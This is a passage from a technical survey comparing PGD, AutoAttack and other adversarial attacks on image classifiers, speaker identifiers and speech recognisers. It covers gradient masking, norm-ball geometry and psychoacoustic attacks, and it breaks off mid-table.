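An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Combining them matters because each one does badly on some network. In its worst case, Auto-PGD on cross-entropy left accuracy 89 points higher than the best of the four did. The largest gap was 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and under 12 for the targeted DLR attack.

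Stronger searches take more computing time. On one CIFAR-10 network, Gao, Wang and colleagues found that AutoAttack with targeted runs took about 100 times as long as 20 steps of PGD.

The table gives the accuracy that remained after each part for six of the networks. The last column is the robust accuracy from the paper that introduced each network.

| Network | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Published |
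|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained, CIFAR-10 (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| PGD-trained, MNIST (Mądry and colleagues) | 98.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% | 89.6% |
| Level-set training, CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Sensible adversarial learning, CIFAR-10 | 91.5% | 56.6% | 35.9% | 35.4% | 61.3% | 34.2% | 57.2% |
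| Training with a different loss, CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

The network with level-set training is the one whose gradients vanished.

### When an attack without gradients wins

Square Attack is usually weaker than the others, which makes it useful for checking whether PGD's gradients are misleading. An attacker who can compute gradients can also query the model, so a gradient attack has more information. For a recording of 80,000 samples, one backward pass gives the effect of a small change to each sample. Learning this from queries would take about 80,000 of them. If a few thousand random queries find more errors than PGD does, the gradients are probably zero or point in unhelpful directions.

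The k-winners-take-all network shows this warning sign. It keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes its output jump as the input changes, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. FAB found no errors beyond those the network already made on clean images. The better of the two Auto-PGD attacks reduced accuracy to 32.3%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%. With 10,000 queries and ten restarts, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images, compared with a published 52.4%.

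A gradient-based attack can miss many errors even when it does more damage than a gradient-free one. For the network trained by sensible adversarial learning, the gradient-free Square Attack did less damage than Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, as expected if the gradients are good, but the targeted attack then found errors on another 21% of the images.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent case, an image classifier that gets its robustness from units that behave like coupled oscillators. Its accuracy was 81.8% under Square Attack and 76.6% under a version of AutoAttack for models with random behaviour. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it is expected to be the weaker of the two. PGD with up to 100 steps and five restarts lowered accuracy to 76.1%, but images made by running PGD on an ordinary network lowered it to 70.6%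 when transferred to the classifier. AutoAttack and direct PGD had therefore each missed damaging perturbations inside the same norm ball for at least 5% of the images. Habibi and colleagues conclude that their AutoAttack figure is not a worst case.

### How much had PGD missed?

Croce and Hein's full evaluation covered networks from 35 papers. Among the networks without random behaviour, AutoAttack produced lower accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of 49. Accuracy was more than 10 points lower for 13 of them and more than 30 points lower for eight. For the remaining network, accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.03 points higher than under a PGD variant with 180 restarts of 200 iterations, which suggests that enough computing power can sometimes make up for a less refined search.

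These drops make PGD look weaker than it is, because many of the original papers ran it with few steps or poor settings. So Croce and Hein also ran a fairer comparison on the 43 networks built to resist l-infinity perturbations. PGD and Auto-PGD each had 100 iterations and five restarts, and PGD could also use momentum. The table shows the fixed-step version of PGD that most often did best, which used a step size of a quarter of the perturbation budget.

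| Loss | PGD with momentum, average accuracy | Auto-PGD, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Carlini-Wagner margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

PGD's loss is a much more serious fault than its step size. On cross-entropy, the adaptive step size lowers robust accuracy by less than one point compared with well-tuned PGD, while changing the loss lowers it by four to five points. Average robust accuracy under AutoAttack for the same 43 networks is 44.6%, about ten points lower than under well-tuned PGD on cross-entropy.

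The ten-point average combines two very different groups of networks. For 30 of the 43 networks, AutoAttack ended within five points of well-tuned PGD on cross-entropy, with an average gap of 2.4 points. PGD failed badly on the other 13, where the average gap was 28 points. A network's accuracy under PGD alone does not show which group it belongs to.

*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) later found the same split using PGD with a better loss, a margin loss, along with a shrinking step size and four restarts of 25 steps. On 42 of 47 networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this PGD came within three points of AutoAttack. On the other five, the gap ranged from 6 to 51 points. One of those five networks kept 66.7% accuracy under PGD but 36.5% under AutoAttack. The paper also tried PGD from better starting points, found by first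 pushing the network's scores in a random direction. This change alone lowered that network's accuracy under PGD from 66.7% to 49.4%. A good loss is therefore not always enough, and the starting point can matter as much.

Their own attack learns which starting directions work on a given network and stops attacking the images that look hardest to break. It beat AutoAttack on every network, but by only 0.1 points on average. For most of these networks, a stronger search within the same norm ball seems unlikely to find many more adversarial examples.

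### The networks trained on PGD

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that gradient attackers will not find much better maxima than PGD does. The evidence for PGD is strongest on the networks for which they made this conjecture. The published robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network they released was 47.0%. Well-tuned PGD on cross-entropy reduced this to 44.8%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 44.0%, so running PGD properly accounted for most of the drop.

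Their MNIST network has had far more scrutiny. Madry and colleagues reported an accuracy of more than 89% under their strongest attacks, and AutoAttack reduced it to 88.5%. They also ran a public contest to attack the network, in which twelve entries did better than PGD with 50 restarts, reducing accuracy to between 88.00% and 88.85%. These entries included new losses, new starting points and an attack on many images jointly. Because such varied methods gave results within a percentage point of one another, there are probably few vulnerable images left to find, although the methods could all miss the same adversarial examples.

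One of the twelve was Square Attack, at 88.25%. It also beat both Auto-PGD attacks by two points on the MNIST network in Croce and Hein's evaluation. By the reasoning above, this may indicate mild gradient masking in a network that many people treat as the standard example of real robustness. An attacker without gradients can do slightly better than PGD even on this network, but this does not contradict the conjecture, which covers only attackers who use gradients.

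For a different MNIST network, the developers proved that accuracy is at least 93.32% under any perturbation within the budget, which gives a check that doesn't depend on attacks. The published accuracy under attack was 96.38%, well-tuned PGD gave 94.98%, and AutoAttack gave 93.96%. AutoAttack's estimate was therefore at most 0.64 percentage points above the true worst-case accuracy, and PGD's was at most 1.66 points above it.

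These results support the conjecture for networks trained on plain PGD, but not for adversarial training in general. PGD overestimated the robustness of several networks by more than 20 points even though their training also used perturbed images, made by methods such as feature scattering and adversarial interpolation. Croce and Hein think these defences probably reshape the loss so that ordinary gradient steps work badly. On several of them, PGD worked best with steps of twice the perturbation budget, which Croce and Hein describe as closer to an informed random search.

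### From images to speech

A speaker identifier gives one score per speaker, so its gradient can vanish in the same way, the DLR is well defined, and AutoAttack can target the nine most likely wrong speakers. Jati and colleagues attacked their speaker identifier with 100 PGD steps, each a fifth of the perturbation budget, which is close to the best fixed setting for images. A better step-size schedule would probably have made the attack only slightly stronger, but separate runs targeting different wrong speakers might have helped more.

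The DLR loss needs a small change for speaker verification, because the model compares a single score with a threshold and has no third-highest score. The distance from the threshold can serve as the margin instead. A two-class detector of synthetic speech also lacks a third score, and dividing its margin by the difference between its two scores would always give 1 or −1, with no gradient.

Keyword spotting, the task of recognising a few fixed commands, is also ordinary classification. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) includes an experiment with a network that distinguished the spoken words "up", "down", "left" and "right" with 99% accuracy. After 200 steps of PGD on the spectrogram, under an l2 budget, its accuracy was zero, so a stronger search could not lower it further. PGD also reduces the accuracy of most undefended speech models to nearly zero. AutoAttack would be informative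 for the speech models that survive PGD.

Few speech researchers use AutoAttack. *NCCR* (2025) evaluates two speaker recognition networks with PGD, a Carlini-Wagner attack and FAKEBOB, a query-based attack. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) builds a dataset of attacks on speaker verification with PGD and a version of PGD that attacks several models at once. Neither paper lists AutoAttack or Auto-PGD among these attacks. Claims of robustness in speaker recognition are therefore open to the kind of correction that Croce and Hein made for images.

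The DLR loss and FAB are harder to apply to transcription because they need a single correct class and a list of competing classes. A recogniser like Whisper picks each token from more than 50,000 possibilities, so a transcript has no single class margin. A tester could add up the margins of all the tokens, but each margin depends on the earlier tokens, so after one mistake the later margins no longer describe the recogniser's output. Auto-PGD's step-size rule needs only a number to maximise, so it works with the usual transcript losses.

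With CTC output, a margin for each frame can also mislead because different frame labels can produce the same text. Suppose three frames are labeled a, a, b, which produces "ab". If the attack flips the middle frame to b, it succeeds by that frame's margin, but a, b, b still produces "ab".

On transcripts, cross-entropy may lead an untargeted attack to use its budget making wrong words more wrong instead of changing words that are still correct. Its gradient weights each token's score by one minus the probability of the correct token. A token that the recogniser gets right with 99.95% probability has a weight of 0.0005, while one that is already wrong, with the correct token at 1%, has a weight of 0.99. A loss that stops changing once a token is clearly wrong, such as the capped Carlini-Wagner margin, would avoid this problem.

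AutoAttack keeps the worst result for each input, and this method does carry over to speech recognition. Suppose one attack produces word error rates of 20% and 90% on two recordings of equal length, and another produces 80% and 30%. Each attack averages 55%, but taking the worse result for each recording gives an average of 85%, which is a better estimate of what an attacker could do.

AutoAttack's goal is also a poor fit for transcripts. Nafez and colleagues run PGD on a loss that covers the whole transcript, so that the attack causes errors throughout it. AutoAttack is designed to make one decision wrong, and a single wrong word can achieve that while the word error rate is still low. A recogniser that withstands AutoAttack may therefore have passed an easier test than PGD.

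## Speech models trained on PGD and tested with other attacks

Speech researchers seldom run AutoAttack, but several groups have trained speech models against PGD and then tested them with other attacks. The speaker identification study by Jati and colleagues is the most direct test. Among attacks that limit the change to each audio sample, PGD did the most damage to their PGD-trained model, as Mądry and colleagues' conjecture predicts, but an l2 attack without that limit defeated the model almost completely.

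### A speaker identifier trained against PGD

Jati and colleagues used 100 hours of LibriSpeech from 251 speakers, with 90% of each speaker's recordings for training and the rest for testing. Their main model was a small convolutional network with 219,000 parameters. They left half of each training batch clean and perturbed the other half with PGD at a budget of 0.002, using only ten steps because more would have required too much computation. For comparison, they trained one model on FGSM examples and another with adversarial Lipschitz regularisation (ALR), which penalises a network when a small change in its input causes a large change in its output. The table shows the share of recordings that each model identified correctly, averaged over ten runs.

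| Attack | No defence | FGSM training | ALR | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 82% | 96% | 92% |
| FGSM | 25% | 20% | 44% | 73% |
| l-infinity Carlini-Wagner | 2% | 9% | 10% | 58% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 0% | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| l2 Carlini-Wagner | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% |

FGSM, PGD and the l-infinity Carlini-Wagner attack all had a budget of 0.002 per sample. On every model, PGD did at least as much damage as the other two. ALR gave no protection against PGD, but it would have looked like a partial defence if FGSM had been the only attack tested.

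Average accuracies don't show how many recordings survive PGD but fail under Carlini-Wagner. Each such recording is a counterexample to the inference that robustness to PGD implies robustness to other attacks, even if PGD breaks more recordings overall. If 5 in every 100 recordings were like this, the trained model's accuracy would fall from 43% under PGD alone to 38% when a recording must survive both attacks to count as correct.

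Longer PGD runs also lowered the trained model's accuracy slightly, from about 48% with 10 steps to 45% with 20 and 43% with 100. Jati and colleagues suggest that 20 to 30 steps may be enough to reach the edge of the ball. But each step was a fifth of the budget, so a sample could cross its whole allowed range in ten steps. The attack's gains after that more likely came from rearranging the noise within the ball, as in Das and Chau's long attacks on transcripts.

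### Which l2 changes fit inside the PGD ball?

Jati and colleagues suggest that the l2 attack succeeded because the training used only l-infinity perturbations. This is plausible, but the two norms overlap, so an l2 attack can end up inside the l-infinity ball. For a recording of $D$ samples, any change $\delta$ satisfies

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{D}\,\|\delta\|_\infty.$$

The first inequality holds because the square of the largest change is one of the terms in the sum of squares. The second holds because the sum has $D$ terms and none is larger than that square. An l-infinity ball of radius $r$ therefore contains the l2 ball of radius $r$ and lies inside the l2 ball of radius $r\sqrt{D}$. For the five-second recording in the earlier example and a PGD budget of 0.002, this gives three ranges:

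| l2 norm of the change | SNR | Position relative to the PGD ball |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.002 | 77 dB or more | Always inside |
| 0.002 to 0.57 | 28 to 77 dB | Inside only if no sample moves by more than 0.002 |
| Above 0.57 | Below 28 dB | Always outside |

Jati and colleagues report a mean SNR of about 75 dB for their l2 attack. In the example, that is an l2 norm of 0.0025, just above the largest norm that guarantees a change lies inside the PGD ball. A change of this size can leave the ball only if at least 63% of its energy is in a single sample, or 21% for a fifteen-second recording at the same level. An attack on a network that reads audio through a spectrogram is unlikely to put that much energy in one sample, because each frame combines hundreds of samples. Nearly all l2 changes at 75 dB should therefore be inside the ball.

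These changes are extremely small. For speech at the example's level, noise at 75 dB has about the same energy as the error from rounding the audio to 16-bit integers. A typical sample moves by 0.3 of a unit, so saving the attacked audio as a 16-bit file would restore most samples to their original values.

The paper does not clearly say which model the 75 dB figure describes, and the meaning of the 9% accuracy depends on this.

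### If the figure describes the trained model

In this case, the l2 result would have little to do with norms, and the condition that failed would be near-best search. The l2 attack left the trained model wrong on 91% of recordings and PGD left it wrong on 57%, so on at least 34% of all recordings the l2 attack succeeded and PGD failed. If the l2 attack's changes to those recordings were as quiet as the mean suggests, nearly all of them were within PGD's limit, but PGD did not find them. The model's true accuracy within its own training budget would then be close to 9%, not the reported 43%.

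PGD could fail where the l2 attack succeeded only if the loss stopped being approximately linear almost immediately. If the loss were linear, an l2 step of 0.0025 would raise it by $0.0025\,\|g\|_2$, where $g$ is the gradient, and a sign step of 0.002 would raise it by $0.002\,\|g\|_1$. When the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, $\|g\|_1$ is about $0.8\sqrt{D}\,\|g\|_2$, or 226 times $\|g\|_2$ in the example. The sign step would then raise the loss about 180 times as much as the l2 step. Severe gradient masking could make the loss uneven enough for PGD to fail, but the l-infinity Carlini-Wagner attack would also have had to miss the changes that the l2 attack found, since it left 58% of recordings correctly identified.

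### If the figure describes the undefended model

The paper discusses SNR before the defences and gives only one figure for each attack and setting, so the 75 dB seems more likely to have come from the undefended model. Fooling the trained model may have required much louder noise, which the l2 attack allowed.

Because of this freedom, accuracies under the two kinds of attack are not directly comparable. Suppose an l2 attack changes every answer of two speaker identifiers, at 75 dB for one and 35 dB for the other. Both have an accuracy of 0%, although fooling the second takes changes 100 times as large. The remaining 9% accuracy in Jati and colleagues' table may only reflect inputs for which the optimiser stopped before finding a successful attack.

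Comparing noise levels can be just as misleading. At the same budget, the l-infinity Carlini-Wagner examples were about 30 dB quieter than the PGD examples. But PGD keeps raising the loss after the answer has changed, so a recording that would fail at 0.0001 per sample may still receive changes of 0.002. The gap therefore does not show that PGD needs 30 dB more noise to cause an error.

If the trained model did need louder noise, the meaning of the result depends on how loud the noise was. Changes that break the per-sample limit but stay above 28 dB are no louder overall than PGD noise can be, so their success would show that robustness in one norm did not carry over to another. If the changes fall below 28 dB, the attacker has used more noise than the PGD budget could allow.

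A tester could settle the question with little work using Jati and colleagues' data. For each l2 example that fools the trained model, the tester would record the largest change to any audio sample. If that change is 0.002 or less, PGD missed the example. A tester could also run PGD in an l2 ball with a fixed SNR, as *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) does with target SNRs from 0 to 40 dB. Running this attack on a model trained on l-infinity PGD would give the model's accuracy at a stated noise level, which the unlimited attack cannot.

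### A second speaker study points to larger changes

In *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021) also found that PGD training gave little protection against an l2 attack. They trained a network on 6,114 speakers, adapted it to identify 40 LibriSpeech speakers and tested it on 1,283 recordings. They then continued training the network on adversarial examples from FGSM or ten-step PGD, at several budgets.

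Their main iterative attack was PGD started from the original recording. They list runs of 7, 50 and 100 steps and present the 50- and 100-step runs as a separate, stronger test, so the results below probably come from the 7-step runs. A longer attack might have lowered those results.

| Training attack and budget | No attack | Iterative attack, 0.001 | Iterative attack, 0.01 | l2 Carlini-Wagner |
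|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| PGD, 0.0001 | 98.8% | 55.9% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| PGD, 0.001 | 97.2% | 90.3% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| PGD, 0.01 | 70.9% | 66.9% | 39.2% | 32.5% |
| FGSM, 0.001 | 97.5% | 80.9% | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| FGSM, 0.01 | 71.9% | 55.5% | 30.6% | 33.1% |
| FGSM, 0.1 | 46.4% | 36.1% | 22.2% | 21.1% |

Across the undefended model and all ten adversarially trained ones, accuracy under Carlini-Wagner differs from accuracy under the iterative attack at 0.01 (the last two columns of the table) by about 4 points on average. The average difference at 0.001 is about 40 points. The model trained with PGD at 0.001, which has 90.3% accuracy under the iterative attack at its training budget and 4.4% under Carlini-Wagner, may therefore be less of a failure than it looks.

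The l2 attack therefore did about as much damage as an l-infinity attack with a perturbation limit ten times the one used to train that model. The simplest explanation is that the l2 attack made larger changes than the model had trained on. The evidence is indirect because the results table does not list the sizes of the Carlini-Wagner perturbations, and the pattern does not hold for the paper's defences that clean the audio before recognition. Still, the evidence makes the same explanation more likely for Jati and colleagues' model.

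Raising the PGD training budget from 0.001 to 0.01 increased accuracy under the l2 Carlini-Wagner attack from 4.4% to 32.5% but reduced accuracy on clean recordings from 97.2% to 70.9%. Above 0.01, PGD training did not converge. The Carlini-Wagner attack ran for only ten steps for each value of its weighting constant, so a longer search might have lowered accuracy below 32.5%.

### PGD and FGSM in the same study

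In these tests, robustness to PGD was a very reliable sign of robustness to FGSM. Joshi and colleagues tested the eleven models with both FGSM and the iterative attack at five budgets, for 55 comparisons. The iterative attack did more damage in 53 of them, and FGSM did more in the other two, by 0.1 and 0.3 points.

The model that is more robust to PGD is not always more robust to FGSM. At a budget of 0.1, the undefended model was 93.4% accurate under FGSM, while the model trained with PGD at 0.001 was 32.3% accurate. PGD reduced both to below 2%. Adversarial training probably made the gradient a better guide to distant parts of the ball, which helps FGSM because it takes only one large step. PGD results can still bound the damage FGSM does to a single model, but they cannot show which of two models is more robust to it.

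Testers who run PGD at several budgets can also detect a poor search from one model's results, without running a second attack. Every change allowed at a small budget is also allowed at a larger one, so accuracy under a perfect search cannot rise as the budget grows. For the model trained with FGSM at 0.1, accuracy under the iterative attack was 22.2% at a budget of 0.01, 37.5% at 0.1 and 42.2% at 0.2. At the largest budget, the attack therefore missed damaging changes for at least 20% of the recordings.

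### An l1 attack with known sizes

The speaker studies don't make clear how large the l2 changes were in attacks on the trained models. Sharma and Chen (2017) reported the sizes of the changes in an image experiment, *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, and these show a gap between norms. They attacked the PGD-trained MNIST network from the public challenge, which had a training budget of 0.3 per pixel.

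Their attack, the elastic-net attack, adds an l1 penalty to the Carlini-Wagner objective:

$$\min_\delta\; c\,f(x+\delta) + \beta\,\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2,$$

where $f$ is the Carlini-Wagner margin and $\|\delta\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes. The squared penalty has almost no slope near zero, so it does little to remove tiny changes. The l1 penalty has the same slope at every size and pushes them all the way to zero. What remains is a large change to a few pixels. With $\beta = 0$, the attack is the ordinary l2 Carlini-Wagner attack.

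Sharma and Chen used three undefended networks to make untargeted adversarial examples from 1,000 images, then tested them on the PGD-trained network. The confidence setting, $\kappa$, is the minimum margin by which a wrong label's score must exceed the correct label's.

| Attack | Attack success rate | Average l2 norm | Average largest change to a pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, budget 0.8 | 99.9% | 13.3 | 0.80 |
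| Carlini-Wagner, $\kappa = 30$ | 71.3% | 3.7 | 0.76 |
| Elastic-net, $\kappa = 10$ | 39.9% | 2.6 | 0.80 |
| Elastic-net, $\kappa = 30$ | 94.5% | 4.2 | 0.97 |

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a PGD perturbation at the training budget can have an l2 norm of up to $0.3 \times \sqrt{784} = 8.4$. The elastic-net attack fooled the network on 94.5% of images with an average l2 norm of half that, but its changes were concentrated enough to exceed the per-pixel limit. The network's robustness therefore did not carry over from one norm to another.

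This result is not evidence that PGD searched its own ball badly. Sharma and Chen made low-confidence Carlini-Wagner examples on a single undefended network and transferred them to the defended one. Only 1.8% succeeded, which is close to the defended network's error rate on clean images. The largest change in each successful example averaged 0.156, about half the budget. A transferred attack is a weak test of the ball's interior, but AutoAttack and entrants to the public challenge had access to the defended network's gradients and also found few additional errors there.

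Sharma and Chen also tried to close the gap by training at larger perturbation budgets. At budgets of 0.4 and above, the network's accuracy fell to 10% or 11% even on clean images, no better than guessing among ten digits. At 0.5, an attacker can turn every pixel the same grey, so no network could do better than guess. In sound, the closest equivalent of the elastic-net attack would add a few loud clicks. Neither speaker study tested such an attack, so their PGD results don't show that the models would withstand it.

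### Recognisers tested with variants of PGD

Evaluations of adversarially trained speech recognisers have mostly used attacks from the same family as PGD. In *MixPGD*, Huq, Zhang and Hu (2023) trained versions of a CTC recogniser with several methods. One of these, feature scattering, makes training examples by pushing the predictions away from those for clean audio, without using the transcripts. Their own method, mixPGD, combines this objective with the usual CTC loss. The table shows word error rates, and the last row uses perturbations made on a different recogniser.

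| Attack | Standard training | FGSM training | PGD training | Feature scattering | mixPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 33.7% | 33.2% | 30.0% | 29.0% |
| FGSM | 48.7% | 40.2% | 39.2% | 39.1% | 35.1% |
| FGSM repeated with momentum | 57.3% | 39.8% | 39.5% | 41.0% | 35.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 69.7% | 40.3% | 39.6% | 45.3% | 35.3% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 75.6% | 40.5% | 41.0% | 47.6% | 35.4% |
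| Transferred PGD, 50 steps | 46.4% | 34.1% | 33.3% | 58.7% | 29.4% |

For the PGD-trained recogniser, the direct attacks all gave error rates within two points of one another. The error rates for the mixPGD recogniser were even closer together. These results agree with the inference that robustness to PGD implies robustness to other gradient-based attacks, but they are weak evidence for it because every direct attack steps along the sign of the gradient with the same budget. Huq and colleagues did not test an l2 or Carlini-Wagner attack.

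A model trained with feature scattering had an error rate of 58.7% on perturbations transferred from another recogniser, 11 points higher than under 100 steps of PGD on its own gradients. Without the transferred attack, feature scattering would have looked like a moderately successful defence. If both attacks used the same budget, direct PGD missed damaging perturbations within that budget. Croce and Hein found the same weakness in image classifiers trained with feature scattering.

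The budget in these experiments is hard to interpret. Huq and colleagues set it to 0.00004 and compare it with the one Jati and colleagues used, which was 50 times larger. Applied to the waveform, it would be 1.3 units on the 16-bit scale, and the SNR in the five-second example would be at least 62 dB. But the recogniser takes mel spectrograms as input, and they do not say whether the attack perturbs those or the audio. The published training algorithm also starts from random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001, which would put about 69% of the values outside the budget, and it includes no projection step. The error rates can rank the five training methods within the paper, but they do not show how much audible noise any of the recognisers can withstand.

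### Seven steps or five hundred

Robustness to PGD may not carry over even to a longer run of PGD. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition*, Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022) put a denoiser in front of a recogniser and trained the system on seven-step PGD in several ways. They tested it on 100 LibriSpeech recordings, first with seven steps of PGD and then with 500. The attacker could compute gradients through both the denoiser and the recogniser. The table gives the word error rate against the true transcript at a budget of 0.01. On clean recordings, every system's rate was below 6%.

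| System | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.6% | 97.8% |
| Denoiser trained on stored adversarial examples | 40.6% | 94.1% |
| Recogniser trained on PGD, no denoiser | 40.4% | 68.8% |
| Denoiser and recogniser trained together on PGD | 12.2% | 62.4% |
| Same, but only the denoiser's weights change | 10.3% | 25.4% |

The two jointly trained systems seem almost equally robust after seven attack steps, but after 500, one has more than twice the error rate of the other. The two systems without joint training also look equally good after seven steps but differ by 25 points after 500. The seven-step test used the same number of steps as the training, so it mostly measured how well each system had learned to resist that particular attack.

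Even the 25.4% is probably optimistic. The attacks were targeted, so errors relative to the true transcript were only a side effect, whereas an untargeted attack would aim for them directly. All the defended systems also added random noise to the input, which makes the gradient vary from step to step.

The targeted results show another limit of training at one budget. At 0.01, the recogniser trained on PGD without a denoiser had a word error rate of 91% against the attacker's phrase, so the attacker mostly failed. At 0.1, which is very loud, the rate fell to 10%, compared with 16% for the undefended recogniser. Joshi and colleagues used only 100 recordings, so this small difference may be due to chance, but the training clearly gave no protection at the larger budget.

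### Recent recognisers still fail under PGD

PGD training has not yet made large modern recognisers robust enough to show whether robustness to PGD carries over to other attacks. Nafez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Whisper medium and Wav2Vec2 with ten-step PGD at an SNR of 22 dB, then attacked them with 50 steps at 27 dB. For speech at the example's level, 27 dB is about 0.0022 per sample, close to Jati and colleagues' budget. Word error rates under this attack were between 54% and 62% in Polish and Portuguese.

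They also trained recognisers on PGD noise made from the public model's gradients, because an attacker would have access to that model but not to the private copy. Their complete defence, TransferBreaker, combines this noise with noise based on both models' gradients, and it penalises changes in the encoder's output. The results for Whisper medium in Polish depend heavily on which model the attacker uses:

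| Training | Clean | PGD on the public model | PGD on the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise from the recogniser in training | 12.9% | 44.0% | 57.0% |
| Noise from the public model | 11.0% | 22.4% | 65.8% |
| TransferBreaker | 12.0% | 24.2% | 57.5% |

Training on the public model's noise gave the lowest error rate when PGD used the public model's gradients and the highest when it used the recogniser's own. The attack and budget are otherwise the same in both columns. A recogniser that withstands noise from the public model may therefore still fail badly if its own weights leak.

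Nafez and colleagues also made one of the broadest comparisons of gradient attacks on speech within the same perturbation ball. They adapted the Carlini-Wagner attack by replacing its margin loss with the transcript loss and projecting the best result into the ball. From AutoAttack, they kept an adaptive-step PGD and a version of Square Attack that changes patches of the spectrogram, and dropped the other two parts, which do not suit transcripts. They compared these two adapted attacks with 1,000-step PGD and five others, running all eight on the same recordings at 27 dB.

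For each of six combinations of language and recogniser, the error rates under the eight attacks were within 2 to 6 points of one another. PGD with 1,000 steps produced higher error rates than Carlini-Wagner in five of the six combinations, and higher than AutoAttack in five. This is what we would expect if robustness to PGD implied robustness to other gradient-based attacks, but all eight attacks used the public model's gradients and were then transferred to the TransferBreaker-trained copy. The comparison shows that the defence is not specific to one way of making transferred noise, but it doesn't show how the attacks would compare if they used the trained model's own gradients. With those gradients, PGD alone raised Whisper's error rate in Polish from 24.2% to 57.5%.

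### Robustness to PGD on the wrong input

Some speech researchers infer robustness to other attacks from robustness to PGD without testing it. Zaatiti, Hajri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards stable AI systems for Evaluating Arabic Pronunciations*, write that a model accurate under PGD is "conventionally considered robust to all other gradient-based" attacks. They trained a small classifier to recognise 112 combinations of Arabic letters and vowel marks. PGD with a budget of 0.05 cut the ordinary classifier's accuracy from 65% to 32%, but the accuracy of a classifier trained on PGD dropped by only 9%. They expect the same pattern under other perturbations but report results only for PGD.

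The classifier's input is a list of 1,024 numbers, the average of the vectors that a pretrained Wav2Vec2 encoder produces from each recording. Zaatiti and colleagues describe these vectors as the input for everything that follows, so the budget of 0.05 apparently limits changes to this list. This differs from limiting changes to the recording, because some changes to the list may correspond to no possible sound, and a faint noise in the audio may move the list by much more than 0.05. Olivier and Raj have shown that gradient attacks can push a Wav2Vec2 encoder's output far enough to ruin transcripts. Testing whether the letter classifier withstands noise added to the recording would require running PGD through the encoder as well.

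## Gradient attacks that do not keep to PGD's norm ball

Some attacks on speech models change a recording in ways that PGD's usual norm ball does not allow. They hide strong noise under louder speech, put a short sound before the first word, or rebuild the whole recording from altered features. PGD does not search outside its norm ball, so robustness to PGD does not imply robustness to these attacks.

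This does not mean that a PGD-robust model will fail. To show that it will, someone has to break a model that withstands PGD with the other attack. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to doing this for speech. The evidence for most of the other attacks below comes from undefended models.

### Noise hidden under louder sounds

Psychoacoustic attacks rely on frequency masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. Qin and colleagues calculate how much noise the speech can hide at each moment. They take the Fourier transform of overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, find the strong peaks, and estimate how far the masking effect of each peak spreads to neighbouring frequencies. Combining these effects with the quietest level people can hear gives a masking threshold $\theta_x(k)$ for each frequency $k$. The attacker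 then minimises

$$L\big(f(x+\delta), t\big) + \alpha \cdot \underset{k}{\mathrm{mean}}\ \max\big(p_\delta(k) - \theta_x(k),\ 0\big),$$

where $t$ is the attacker's chosen transcript and $p_\delta(k)$ is the level of the noise in decibels. The second term is zero wherever the noise is below the threshold, so the attacker can make masked noise louder at no cost.

Qin and colleagues found it hard to minimise both terms from the start, so they split the attack into two stages. The first stage sets $\alpha$ to zero and runs targeted PGD in an l-infinity ball, which they gradually shrink. The second stage starts from the result and removes the limit on each sample, so only the masking penalty restrains the noise. In this stage, the attack increases $\alpha$ every 20 steps if the recogniser still outputs the target, and lowers it every 50 steps if the recogniser does not.

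All 1,000 of their examples made Lingvo, an undefended speech recogniser, output the chosen sentence. Listeners reported background noise in 23% of the examples they heard, close to the 19% for clean recordings. They judged an example and its original to be identical 76% of the time, compared with 85% for two copies of the same clip.

Each attack allows some perturbations that the other forbids. Suppose a vowel has a strong component with an amplitude of 0.1, which masks a neighbouring tone 20 dB weaker. The psychoacoustic attack may add that tone at an amplitude of 0.01, five times a PGD budget of 0.002. In a pause, nothing masks added noise, so the psychoacoustic attack can add almost none, while PGD may still add a faint hiss.

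A PGD-trained recogniser might block the first stage within a small norm ball, but the attacker can start with a larger one. Żelasko and colleagues used an initial limit of 0.01 per sample for DeepSpeech 2 and 0.75 for Espresso, a transformer recogniser. Samples range from −1 to 1, so a limit of 0.75 barely restricts the perturbation. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* instead uses the psychoacoustic model from the start.

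Żelasko and colleagues also trained both recognisers on recordings with added random noise, which made them somewhat more robust to seven-step PGD. The table gives word error rates.

| Recogniser | PGD, 0.001 | PGD, 0.01 | Psychoacoustic: error against the true text | Psychoacoustic: error against the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
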